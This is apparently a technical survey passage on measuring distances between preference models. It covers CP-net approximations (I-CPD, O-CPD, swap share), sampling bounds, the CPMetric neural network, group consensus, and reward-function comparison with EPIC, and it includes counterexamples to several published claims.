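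### I-CPD: dropping the shared order

People whose preferences depend on different things may not share any order O. I-CPD, the induced CP-net distance, does not need one because it uses the arrows around each feature instead of the feature's place in a list. If a feature has s children after merging, each row on which its tables disagree gets the weight 2^(m−1−k+s).

A row determines 2^(m−1−k) swaps, which gives the first part of the exponent. The factor 2^s adds pairs in which the children differ too. In the dinner net, fish soup with either wine ranks above vegetable soup with either wine. The row for soup determines only two swaps, but four pairs follow from it, and its weight is 2^(2−1−0+1) = 4. When children have several parents, the factor is only a rough estimate, because a child's preference may not depend on this parent in every row of its table.

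I-CPD is the total weight of the rows on which the tables disagree, divided by the total weight of all rows. For N1 and N2, each of the three rows has weight 4 and the tables disagree on one, so I-CPD is 4/12, or 0.333. It is also 0.333 for N1 and N3, as it should be.

Loreggia and colleagues print a slightly different denominator. It sums over features, so a table with many rows counts only once. For the dinner net, the denominator is 4 for soup plus 1 for wine, or 5. Reversing every preference in the net changes one row of weight 4 and two rows of weight 1, so the distance from the net to its reverse would be 6/5. But the paper states that opposite nets are at distance 1, which is true only if the sum runs over rows.

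Loreggia and colleagues claim that I-CPD is a metric but leave out the proof, which they describe as similar to the one for O-CPD. The claim is false with either denominator. Three diners are enough to show it:

- Ada prefers fish soup and white wine, each regardless of the other.
- Ben has the dinner net. He prefers fish soup, white wine with fish and red wine with vegetables.
- Dev prefers vegetable soup and white wine, each regardless of the other.

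| Pair | I-CPD, sum over rows | I-CPD as printed | Normalised KTD, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Ada and Dev | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben and Dev | 5/6 | 1 | 3/4 |

Going from Ben to Dev by way of Ada gives 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, less than the direct distance of 5/6. With the printed denominator, the detour is 7/10 and the direct distance is 1. All three nets are acyclic and share the order soup, wine, so the claim is false even if I-CPD is restricted to O-legal nets.

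The triangle inequality fails for I-CPD because the weight of a row depends on which two nets we compare. Ada's and Dev's nets have no arrows, so when we compare them, the row for soup has half of the total weight. When we compare either net with Ben's, soup is a parent of wine, and its row has two thirds of the weight. O-CPD inherits the triangle inequality from the Kendall distance because it compares two lists, but I-CPD is not computed from lists.

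This hardly matters for a single comparison, but clustering and search methods that use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons could miss the nearest CP-net.

### Counting only the swaps

The *swap disagreement* of Ali and colleagues leaves out the pairs that I-CPD tries to infer. Each row on which the tables disagree reverses 2^(m−1−k) swaps, and there are m × 2^(m−1) swaps in all. The share of swaps that two nets rank differently is therefore

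swap share = Σ 2^(m−1−k) / (m × 2^(m−1)).

This is 4/12, or 0.333, both for N1 and N2 and for N1 and N3. The calculation is exact at each step and takes time polynomial in the size of the tables.

The swap share is also a metric. A net with complete tables ranks every swap, so we can write it as a fixed list of yes-or-no answers and count the answers on which two nets differ. For the three diners, the swap share is 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which happen to equal the KTD values. The swap share also works for nets with cycles, where KTD is undefined.

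Two other papers use much the same measure. *A CP-Net based Qualitative Composition Approach for an IaaS Provider* (2021) describes matching a cloud provider's net with its customers' by the ratio of common edges to total edges in the two graphs of outcomes. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) uses the share of swaps that two nets rank the same way. It covers nets with constraints on which outcomes are possible, and requires both nets to have the same arrows and constraints.

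Alkhiri and Mouhoub give an example in which two diners agree about the main dish and the side dish but differ on two of the four rows of the wine table. They calculate a similarity of 2/12, but their formula gives 10/12, because the diners rank only 2 of the 12 swaps differently.

Their formula also counts swaps between meals that the constraints rule out. One of their constraints requires beef and salad, leaving only the choice between red and white wine. Two diners who disagree only about the wine would score 11/12, even though they disagree about the only choice they have. A measure for constrained choices should count only swaps between feasible outcomes.

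Even without constraints, the swap share has a serious weakness. Swaps make up 12 of the 28 pairs with three features, but only about 2 per cent of all pairs with nine. The rest depends on chains of flips, which the swap share ignores. Wicker's chain from A to B to C shows the effect:

| Comparison | Normalised KTD | O-CPD, order A, B, C | I-CPD | Swap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 and N2 | 0.375 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
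| N1 and N3 | 0.375 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chain, A's table reversed | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Chain, B's table reversed | 0.321 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Chain, C's table reversed | 0.179 | 0.143 | 0.200 | 0.333 |

In the chain, O-CPD is within 0.04 of the true value for all three changes, because the arrows make A more important than B and B more important than C. The swap share is the same for each change. I-CPD gives C less weight but weights A and B equally. Without arrows, O-CPD is less accurate than the other two measures, and it is the only one that gives N2 and N3 different values.

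For nets without arrows, I-CPD and the swap share both equal the fraction of features on which the nets disagree. If two such nets disagree on one feature out of twenty, both measures are 0.05, while KTD is about 0.25. KTD also increases with the number of features on which the nets disagree, so we can use either measure to tell which of two such nets is closer to a given one. But a threshold chosen for KTD would be far too lenient for these measures.

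### How far O-CPD can be off

O-CPD and KTD count a pair the same way if both nets rank it, so errors come only from pairs that at least one net leaves unranked. O-CPD counts such a pair as 0 or 1, depending on how the sorting orders it. KTD counts it as p if only one net ranks it and as 0 if neither does. For each such pair, O-CPD can therefore be too high by at most 1 or too low by at most p.

To turn this into a bound, we need the largest possible number of incomparable pairs. Take a net of m independent two-valued features. As in the earlier count for N1 and N2, each feature allows three possibilities if one outcome is to be at least as good as another throughout. This gives 3^m cases, and in 2^m of them the two outcomes are identical. That leaves 3^m − 2^m ranked pairs, so the number of incomparable pairs is

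2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1) − 3^m + 2^m.

This is 9 for three features, as in N1, and 55 for four.

The formula printed by Loreggia and colleagues gives 15 and 157 instead. The second number can't be right, because 16 outcomes form only 120 pairs. The formula groups the outcomes by i, the number of features at the less-preferred value. Its binomial coefficient should count the ways to choose from the other m − i features, but it is printed with m − 1. With m − i, the formula gives 9 and 55.

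Loreggia and colleagues also state that no acyclic net leaves more pairs incomparable than a net of independent features, and give an intuition for it. A short proof starts by choosing a nonempty set of features on which two outcomes will differ and fixing the values of all the others. There are 3^m − 2^m ways to do this, because each feature is either in the set or fixed at one of two values, and the set can't be empty. Among the outcomes with those fixed values, an acyclic net always ranks one above all the rest, including the outcome that differs from it on every feature in the set. Each choice therefore yields at least one ranked pair, and different choices yield different pairs, so every acyclic net ranks at least 3^m − 2^m pairs.

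The resulting bound on the error is very loose, as Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge. With nine independent features, 85 per cent of the pairs (111,645 of 130,816) are incomparable, and with twenty features, 99.4 per cent are. Because the distance runs from 0 to 1, an error bound of that size rules out almost no values.

Large errors can occur. For the nets N1 and N3 with the order A, B, C, O-CPD is as far below KTD as possible, because the sorting puts all ten one-sided pairs in the same order for both nets.

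### Accuracy and speed on random nets

Because the bound is so uninformative, Loreggia and colleagues relied on experiments. They generated 1,000 random nets for each number of features from two to nine and set p to 1/2. A feature could have as many parents as the net allowed in nets with up to six features, and at most five in larger nets.

At nine features, KTD took about 33 seconds for one pair of nets, while O-CPD and I-CPD each took 27 milliseconds. The approximations were therefore about 1,200 times faster, although Loreggia and colleagues describe the gain as almost four orders of magnitude. On the smallest nets KTD was faster, because the approximations take some time to merge the tables.

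To measure accuracy, they drew three nets at a time and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. When the nets shared a feature order, O-CPD gave a different answer from KTD in about 9 per cent of cases and I-CPD in about 13 per cent, whereas guessing would be wrong about half the time. The rates for both measures stayed fairly stable as the number of features grew.

They also tried cosine similarity and Euclidean distance on the merged tables. Both measures give every row the same weight, and both were wrong more often than O-CPD and I-CPD, so weighting the rows helps. They did not test the swap share.

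Loreggia and colleagues' other result, that the approximations are never more than 10 per cent away from the true distance, needs more caution. They report a mean percentage error, which for I-CPD settles at around 7 per cent on nets without a shared order. Their formula averages (KTD − approximation)/KTD without taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, O-CPD is 52 per cent too high for N1 and N2 and 62 per cent too low for N1 and N3, but the formula gives an average error of under 5 per cent over the two comparisons.

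Loreggia and colleagues' later paper on a neural network does report absolute errors. On random nets, I-CPD's mean absolute error was 0.058 with three features, falling to 0.037 with seven. The neural network's errors were smaller. I-CPD's errors are modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distances between random nets roughly follow a bell curve, so few pairs are very close or very far apart. The average error is therefore weak evidence of how accurate I-CPD is for two people who agree on almost everything.

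Neither paper used preferences from real people. Loreggia and colleagues say they generated nets at random because they lacked real-world data, and a uniform draw strongly favours nets with many arrows. Only 8 of the 488 nets with three two-valued features have no arrows, and only 16 of the 481,776 nets with four such features have none. Nets like N1, for which O-CPD depends heavily on the chosen order, are therefore almost absent from the larger samples.

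Real preferences may well be closer to N1. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that most people's preferences about a feature don't depend on many other features. If so, the error rates of 9 and 13 per cent come from a kind of net that is unlike most people's preferences, and nobody knows whether the rates for real people would be higher or lower.

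### Finding a consensus by swap disagreement

A group that wants a single CP-net to represent its members can look for the one with the smallest total swap disagreement. A feature's table alone determines all swaps of that feature, so we can treat each feature separately. For every swap, the best choice is whatever most members prefer.

The result can be hard to write down because it can be much larger than the original tables. Suppose 19 travellers each have a preference about a twentieth feature, and each traveller's preference depends on a different one of the other 19 features. Together their tables for the twentieth feature have 38 rows. But any of the 19 values can decide a 10 to 9 vote, so the consensus table needs all 19 features as parents and has 2^19 = 524,288 rows. In 2024 Ali and colleagues showed that the number of people causes this growth. If that number stays fixed, merging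 all the parents and taking the majority in each row gives the best table in linear time.

A much simpler method is to pick the member's table with the smallest total distance to the others. Its total is at most twice the best possible. If A is the member's table closest to the ideal consensus, then by the triangle inequality, the distance from A to any other member's table is at most A's distance to the consensus plus the other table's. Summed over the group, these distances are at most twice the total for the consensus. This argument doesn't apply to I-CPD, which violates the triangle inequality.

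The factor can come arbitrarily close to two. Suppose four travellers prefer June to September, except that each prefers September for one combination of transport and lodging, and this combination is different for each traveller. A table that always ranks June first differs from each traveller's table by one swap, for a total of 4. Any traveller's own table differs from each of the other three by two swaps, for a total of 6, so the ratio is 3/2. As the number of such features grows, with one traveller for every combination, the ratio approaches 2.

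To do better in such cases, Ali and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps only the members' choices of parents. For each set of parents that some member uses, it fills in the best possible table by majority, then returns the best of these tables. In the example, it finds that always preferring June is best. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and never does worse than picking a member's table. As of 2024, they knew of no case in which its total exceeded 4/3 of the optimum, but they had not proved that none exists.

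Picking a member's table is already that good if every feature has at most one parent. Ali and colleagues proved in 2025 that the best member's table is then within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum. An example with three travellers shows that no smaller factor is possible. The first always prefers June. The second prefers June if he goes by train and September if he flies, and the third prefers June with a hotel and September with a campsite. Following the majority, which prefers September only for a flight with a campsite, gives 3 disagreements in total, while using any one traveller's table gives 4.

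The tables for different features may come from different people, so the combined net can contain a cycle even if no member's net does. A cycle may make the net's preferences contradict one another, so a final check for cycles is necessary.

Loreggia and colleagues had earlier connected O-CPD with a way of voting on CP-nets. In *sequential plurality*, a group decides the features one at a time in the order O, each by majority given the values already chosen. Suppose the members' CP-nets are changed so that they all have the same best outcome, and the total O-CPD between the old and new CP-nets is as small as possible. They claim that this shared best outcome is always the winner under sequential plurality.

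An example with eleven diners disproves this. Six prefer fish soup and always want white wine. The other five prefer vegetable soup, and want white wine with vegetables and red with fish. Voting on the soup and then the wine selects fish soup with white wine, each by 6 to 5. To make that meal everyone's favourite, the five diners have to change their minds about soup, which reverses 4 pairs each, and about wine with fish, which reverses 1 pair each, for a total of 25. Making vegetable soup with white wine everyone's favourite only requires the other six to change their minds about soup, for a total of 24.

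A related claim by Loreggia and colleagues does hold. If the members of the nearest group must agree on the whole net, not just the best outcome, the majority in each merged row gives the net with the smallest total O-CPD. That net's best outcome is the winner of the sequential vote.

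## Estimating the distance by sampling or with a trained network

O-CPD and I-CPD are fast, but neither has a useful error bound for two particular nets. Estimating the distance from a random sample of pairs of outcomes does provide one. Sampling works for any two preference models, even a CP-net and a reward function, as long as we can find out how each model ranks a given pair. A neural network trained on known distances is faster than I-CPD, but it has no error bound.

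### Sampling pairs of outcomes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two outcomes by picking a random value for every feature of each. If they are identical, draw again.
2. Find out how each model ranks them.
3. Write down the pair's KTD penalty, which is 0, p or 1.
4. Repeat, then average the penalties.

Four draws for N1 and N2, with p = 1/2, might look like this:

| Pair drawn | N1 prefers | N2 prefers | Penalty |
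|---|---|---|---|
| abc and a′bc′ | abc | unranked | 1/2 |
| ab′c and a′b′c | ab′c | a′b′c | 1 |
| abc′ and ab′c | unranked | unranked | 0 |
| abc and ab′c | abc | abc | 0 |

The average is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Every pair is equally likely to be drawn, so with more draws the average approaches KTD divided by the number of pairs, which is 9/28 ≈ 0.321 here.

Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many draws are enough. If n independent draws each give a value between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 95 per cent confidence this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

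n ≥ ln(40)/(2ε²) ≈ 1.844/ε².

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 therefore requires 738 pairs, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires 18,445. The formula does not depend on the number of outcomes, so 738 pairs are enough whether the outcomes have nine features or fifty.

Ha and Haddawy used Chebyshev's inequality when they sampled linear extensions. Here it would require 2,000 pairs for an error of 0.05 and 50,000 for 0.01, because it uses only the variance of the draws, which can be as large as 1/4.

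The required sample grows slowly with the size of the group. Among 10,000 people there are about 50 million distances. To estimate all of them within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, we divide the 5 per cent risk among the 50 million distances, which raises n from 738 to 4,284. We can run each person's model once on the same 4,284 pairs, then estimate each distance by comparing two lists of outputs. Using the same pairs for everyone also preserves the triangle inequality when p is at least 1/2, because the inequality then holds for each pair separately. The estimates then fail to be a metric only if two different orderings agree on every sampled pair.

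The pairs can also be lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. There are infinitely many lotteries, so Ha and Haddawy proposed sampling them. To draw a lottery over n outcomes, they split the interval from 0 to 1 at n − 1 random points and use the lengths of the n pieces as the probabilities. The distance between two people's preferences is the probability that they disagree about which of two random lotteries is better.

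If one person assigns three outcomes the utilities 0, α and 1, and another assigns them 0, β and 1, this distance is |α − β|/3. When α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the two people rank the outcomes in the same order but disagree about one in five pairs of lotteries. This example is a good test for a sampling program because the exact answer is known.

Ha and Haddawy draw lotteries uniformly to assume as little as possible, but they recommend using the actual options when these are known. Likewise, if an agency sells only 40 of the possible trips, the pairs should come from those 40.

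### When it is slow to rank a pair

Ranking a pair is quick with a reward function, which requires computing two scores, and with an LP-tree, which requires following one path down from the root. A CP-net may require two dominance tests per pair, one in each direction, so comparing two nets on 738 pairs takes up to 2,952 tests. In a tree-shaped net with twenty two-valued features, each test takes on the order of 400 steps, for a total of about 1.2 million, compared with the 11 trillion for working out the whole ordering of a single net.

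For other CP-nets there may be no quick test, and we have to search through chains of flips. With twenty features, one search can pass through a million outcomes. Sampling still reduces the work by a factor of about 700, because 738 pairs need at most 1,476 searches in each net, while the full ordering needs one search from each of the 1,048,576 outcomes. But with forty features, a single search could pass through a trillion outcomes, and sampling is no longer practical.

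If we have to search anyway, it is better to draw single outcomes than pairs. One search follows all worsening flips from an outcome, and another follows all improving flips. Together they show how the net ranks that outcome against every other. We can then average the penalties over all pairs that include the outcome. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so 738 random outcomes give the same guarantee as 738 random pairs. The estimate is usually more accurate for the same number of searches.

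### When most pairs are unranked

The average over all pairs can be nearly useless for CP-nets with many features. A net of m independent two-valued features ranks 3^m − 2^m pairs, as counted earlier, and no acyclic net ranks fewer. For large m this is about 2 × (3/4)^m of all pairs, so each added feature cuts the share of ranked pairs by about a quarter.

| Features | Share of pairs ranked | Average number of draws for 738 ranked pairs |
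|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 43% | 1,700 |
| 10 | 11% | 6,700 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 116,000 |
| 30 | 0.04% | 2.1 million |

With twenty features, a random sample of 738 pairs contains on average fewer than five pairs that the net ranks. Even if we reverse every preference in such a net, the KTD between the original and the reversed net, divided by the number of all pairs, is only 0.006. An error of 0.05 is eight times as large, so we could not use the estimate to tell a net from its reverse.

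The normalised distance of Loreggia and colleagues avoids this because it divides by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks. To estimate it, we draw pairs at random and discard those that neither net ranks, until we have kept 738. The kept pairs are a uniform sample of the pairs that at least one net ranks, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies. In the four draws for N1 and N2, discarding the unranked pair changes the estimate to 1.5/3 = 0.5, compared with a true value of 0.375.

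Discarding unusable pairs is practical when each test is quick. Even if only 0.6 per cent of pairs are usable, estimating the distance between two tree-shaped nets with twenty features takes fewer than 200 million steps. The method is too slow when every test requires a long search.

If neither net has arrows, we can draw ranked pairs directly:

1. Toss a coin to choose one of the two nets.
2. For each feature, pick one of three possibilities with equal probability: both outcomes have the preferred value, both have the other value, or only the better outcome has the preferred value.
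3. If the two outcomes are identical, repeat step 2.
4. If the other net also ranks the pair, in either direction, keep it with probability 1/2. Otherwise always keep it.

Step 2 works because one outcome ranks above another in such a net exactly when it is at least as good on every feature. Step 4 is necessary because a pair that both nets rank can be drawn from either one and would otherwise count twice. For N1 and N2, each of the 24 pairs that count then has a 1/38 chance of being kept per attempt. We keep at least half of the drawn pairs on average, so about 1,500 attempts are enough to collect 738 pairs, however many features there are.

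Drawing pairs directly is more useful when only one of the models is a net without arrows, since a formula gives the exact distance between two such nets. We can draw pairs that this net ranks and record how often the other model contradicts it. For example, N2 reverses 4 of N1's 19 ranked pairs and leaves 5 unranked. The result is not KTD, because it omits the pairs that only the other model ranks, but it can answer a question about one person's stated preferences.

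Drawing ranked pairs with equal probability is harder when the net has arrows. A random sequence of worsening flips always leads to a lower-ranked outcome, but pairs connected by many such sequences come up more often than others. To correct for this, we would have to know how much more often.

### A network trained on exact distances

In 2018, Loreggia and colleagues tried to predict KTD with a neural network, a formula with many weights that training adjusts to reduce the error on examples. Their network, CPMetric, takes two CP-nets and estimates the normalised distance between them.

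The trained network takes each net as two matrices. One records the arrows as a normalised Laplacian, which also reflects how many arrows meet at each feature. The other records the tables, with a row for each feature, a column for every combination of values of the other features, and the preferred value in each cell.

Two encoders, one for each net, turn these matrices into short lists of numbers. Further layers take both lists, joined end to end, and estimate the distance. One version outputs one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, and the other outputs a single number. For the single number, the paper describes an output layer of one unit with a softmax function. Softmax scales its outputs to add up to 1, so a lone unit would always give 1, and Loreggia and colleagues presumably used a different function.

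They also tried pretraining the encoders as parts of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This requires only CP-nets, without the distances between them. One design used separate autoencoders for the arrows and the tables, and another combined them. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct the tables almost perfectly within three passes through the data, but continued to make noticeable errors on the arrows.

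For each number of features from three to seven, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random nets. They trained on the pairs among 900 of them, tested on the pairs among the other 100, and repeated this with ten different splits. With more than three features, each training set had about 800,000 examples. The table gives the results of the combined autoencoder, but the running times are for the plain autoencoder.

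| Features | Mean error, I-CPD | Mean error, CPMetric | Time, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.69 ms | 0.087 ms |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 1.09 ms | 0.098 ms |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 1.85 ms | 0.100 ms |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 3.16 ms | 0.114 ms |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 4.65 ms | 0.138 ms |

On the task of judging which of two nets is closer to a third, CPMetric was 8 times as fast as I-CPD with three features and 34 times as fast with seven, excluding training time. Pretraining made little difference. Without it, the mean error was 0.047 with three features and between 0.025 and 0.027 with more.

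CPMetric's lead in accuracy over I-CPD shrank after four features, because I-CPD improved and CPMetric did not. CPMetric's error was 54 per cent lower with four features and 32 per cent lower with seven. When the task was to choose one of ten intervals, the lead had almost disappeared at seven features, where CPMetric was off by 0.327 intervals on average and I-CPD by 0.334. The version with separate autoencoders did worse than I-CPD, at 0.383.

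### Deciding which net is closer

Many applications only need to know which of two distances is smaller. For example, a system might have to decide whether an action fits the user's preferences better than it fits a set of ethical rules. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, tested this kind of comparison on 1,000 random triples for each number of features. The table shows how often each method identified the closer net, again with the combined autoencoder.

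| Features | I-CPD | CPMetric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| 6 | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 89.9% | 85.1% |

I-CPD was better every time, even though its estimates were less accurate. Loreggia and colleagues suspect that the direction of the errors explains this. Overestimating both distances by 0.04 preserves their order, but overestimating one by 0.02 and underestimating the other by 0.02 can reverse it if the distances are close. Training had reduced only the size of the errors, and Loreggia and colleagues suggest trying other training objectives. An obvious candidate is training on triples, with the closer net as the correct answer.

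This result weakens the case for CPMetric considerably, because Loreggia and colleagues proposed it for making comparisons, as part of a system for aligning decisions with ethical principles. With seven features, CPMetric made about 50% more mistakes than I-CPD while saving less than five milliseconds.

### How much the network learned

The distances between random nets roughly follow a bell curve, so somebody who always guessed the middle would often be close. Loreggia and colleagues do not report the error of such a constant guess. Their only baseline besides I-CPD is a random choice among the ten intervals, with an F-score of about 0.19, compared with about 0.7 for CPMetric. (The F-score is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.)

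We can estimate the missing baseline from the reported values of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the agreement between two sets of labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance. If we treat the F-score as the share of correct intervals, the kappas imply a chance agreement of about 14 per cent with three features and 30 per cent with seven. The distances must therefore be more tightly clustered in the larger nets. If they follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.20 with three features and 0.09 with seven, and a constant guess would have a mean error of about 0.16 and 0.075 respectively.

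On this rough estimate, CPMetric's error is a quarter to a third that of a constant guess, so it learned much more than the middle of the distribution of distances. But an error of 0.025 with seven features is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. I-CPD's error of 0.037 is only half that of a constant guess.

The clustering is also hard to correct. When Loreggia and colleagues balanced the data by leaving out some of the common distances, the results got much worse. With three features, the mean error rose from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals. They explain that each net has only one other net at distance 1 and only itself at distance 0, so there are few examples to balance with. As with I-CPD, the average error is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on nets that are almost the same.

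The results for three features deserve little weight. Only 488 nets with three features exist, so 1,000 random draws must include many repeats. Unless Loreggia and colleagues removed them, most of the nets in the test also appeared in training. With so few nets, one could also calculate all 118,828 pairwise distances once and look them up.

### Why it is hard to use on larger nets

Every training example needs an exact KTD, which takes exponential time to compute. Loreggia and colleagues needed 33 seconds per distance with nine features. At that rate, the 499,500 distances among 1,000 nets would take about 190 days. Working out each net's ordering only once would save time, but the orderings still grow exponentially.

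The input grows exponentially too. The matrix for the tables has one cell for every swap, or 448 cells with seven features and more than 10 million with twenty. The running times in the experiments hardly rose, and Loreggia and colleagues took this as a sign that the network could handle larger nets. But just reading a matrix of 10 million cells would take far longer than I-CPD takes on nets with short tables. The size of the matrices also depends on the number of features, so each number of features needs its own network. Loreggia and colleagues hoped to reuse encoders from small nets for larger ones, but left this for future work.

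With seven features there are only 8,128 pairs of outcomes, and a sample can match CPMetric without training. The mean error of a sample of n ranked pairs is at most about 0.4/√n, or 0.025 for 256 pairs. A network could still be worthwhile for a service that compares the same kind of CP-net millions of times, but the published experiments do not include this case.

CPMetric's output is also not guaranteed to be a metric. Because the last layers take the two encoded nets one after the other, exchanging the nets can change the result. A net may also have a positive distance from itself, and the triangle inequality may fail. If both nets instead went through the same encoder and the output were the sum of the absolute differences between the two resulting lists of numbers, the distance would be symmetric, satisfy the triangle inequality, and be zero for identical nets. KTD with p = 1/2 has the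 same form before normalisation, since it is half the number of ordered pairs that appear in only one of two lists. Different nets could still have distance zero if the encoder gave them the same numbers.

### Later work on learned preferences

*ResponseRank* (2025), which is more recent than CPMetric (2018 and 2019), trains a reward model to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another. To test this, it introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares the true and predicted sizes of the gaps in utility between pairs of options. The correlation is 1 if the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones. Because it ignores which option in a pair is better, it can supplement a distance between orderings but not replace it. A model that reverses every preference but keeps the sizes of the gaps would score 1, although its Kendall distance from the true ordering would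 be as large as possible.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) looks for a short set of logical rules that approximates a network trained on one user's preferences. *Fidelity* is how closely the rules match the network. Like the other comparisons discussed here, this one is between two models of preferences over the same options, but its purpose is to explain a network rather than to compare two people.

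*Ethics2vec* is closer to the original aim of CPMetric. It argues that human and artificial values can be aligned only if both are represented in a common metric space. Its example is a medical agent that must weigh the cost of a treatment against the value of a human life. A CP-net can leave two such options unranked, but a distance between two points does not show whether the difference comes from opposite rankings or from missing ones.

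### Choosing a method

For a single comparison, the following order of preference makes sense:

1. Compute the distance exactly if there are at most about ten two-valued features, if both models are reasonably small LP-trees, or if neither CP-net has arrows.
2. If it is quick to rank a pair in both models, sample until 738 pairs are left that at least one model ranks, or 18,445 if an error of 0.05 is too large.
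3. If ranking a pair takes a long search, use I-CPD, or O-CPD under several feature orders. With up to about twenty features, a sample of outcomes can serve as a check.

A trained network makes sense only for a very large number of comparisons between nets with the same few features, and only if the training nets resemble the ones it will compare. Before relying on it, one should measure its error on real nets with known distances, including some nearly identical ones. If the question is only which of two nets is closer to a third, I-CPD is the better choice on the published evidence.

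## Comparing reward functions by the orderings they induce

A reward function for trips scores a fixed list of options. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, the options are whole ways of behaving. There are infinitely many, so researchers can't count the reversed pairs. Instead, they compare the reward functions directly, after removing the differences that don't affect the ranking.

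### How a reward function ranks policies

At each step the program takes an action a in a *state* s and arrives in a next state s′. The reward for this move is a number R(s, a, s′). The *return* is the sum of all rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. A *policy* sets the probability of each action in each state. A reward function ranks policies by their expected return.

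Suppose a problem has a single state and three actions, x, y and z. One reward function gives them rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3, 1 and 0. Both put the actions in the same order, so the Kendall distance between the two orders is zero. A policy that chooses x or z with equal probability earns 1.5 per step on average under either function. Always choosing y earns 2 under the first and 1 under the second, so the two functions rank these policies differently. The ranking of policies depends on the sizes of the gaps between the actions' rewards, which the ranking of the actions leaves out.

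Policies in a single state are the same as the lotteries Ha and Haddawy sampled. By their formula, these two reward functions order about one in nine random pairs of policies differently.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

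Three changes never affect the ranking of policies, provided that the process runs forever with γ below 1:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Adding a constant* c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ).
- *Potential shaping* picks a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Designers use shaping to give a learner earlier feedback, for instance by rewarding each step towards a goal. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies because the added terms cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The s₁ terms cancel, as do those for each later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). No policy can influence the starting state, so every expected return shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in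 which all states have the same potential. If a task can end early, however, a constant adds more to long runs than to short ones and may change the ranking.

Whether a fourth change is harmless depends on the environment. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states. A reward of 1 for both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Skalse and colleagues call such changes *S′-redistribution*. They cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when the functions differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

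Having the same best policy is a much weaker condition than inducing the same ordering. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The program goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. The usual test, training a policy on the learned reward and watching what it does, would not reveal the mistake while A is reachable.

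### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has three steps.

1. Remove the shaping. Draw random states S and S′ and a random action A, independently of each other, and replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E is the average over the draws. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s, it has lowered the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The first term in the brackets does the same for s′, and the last removes constants.
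2. Rescale. Compute the correlation r between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of moves, the *coverage distribution*. Correlation ignores positive scaling.
3. Turn the correlation into a distance, √((1 − r)/2). It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

With a single state, the first step only subtracts the mean. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) become (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) and (1/3, 4/3, −5/3). The products of matching entries add up to 33/9, and the squares of each list add up to 42/9, so r is 33/42, or 0.786, and the distance is 0.33.

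| Rewards for x, y, z | Pairs of actions reversed | EPIC distance | Random pairs of policies reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) | 0 of 3 | 0.19 | 11% |
| (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 22% |
| (2.1, 2, 0) and (2, 2.1, 0) | 1 of 3 | 0.04 | 3% |

The last two rows have the same Kendall distance, although the disagreement in the last row is negligible. EPIC gives these rows different distances, and so does the last column, which uses only rankings, but of policies instead of actions. Although EPIC is calculated from numerical rewards, it depends on how often two reward functions disagree about mixtures of actions.

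EPIC is a *pseudometric*, meaning that it meets all the requirements of a metric except that two different reward functions may be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains this choice by noting that functions that assign different rewards can have the same optimal policies and should then count as equal.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

The *regret* is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that if R₁ is the true reward and a program optimises R₂ instead, the regret is at most

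16K × ‖R₁‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

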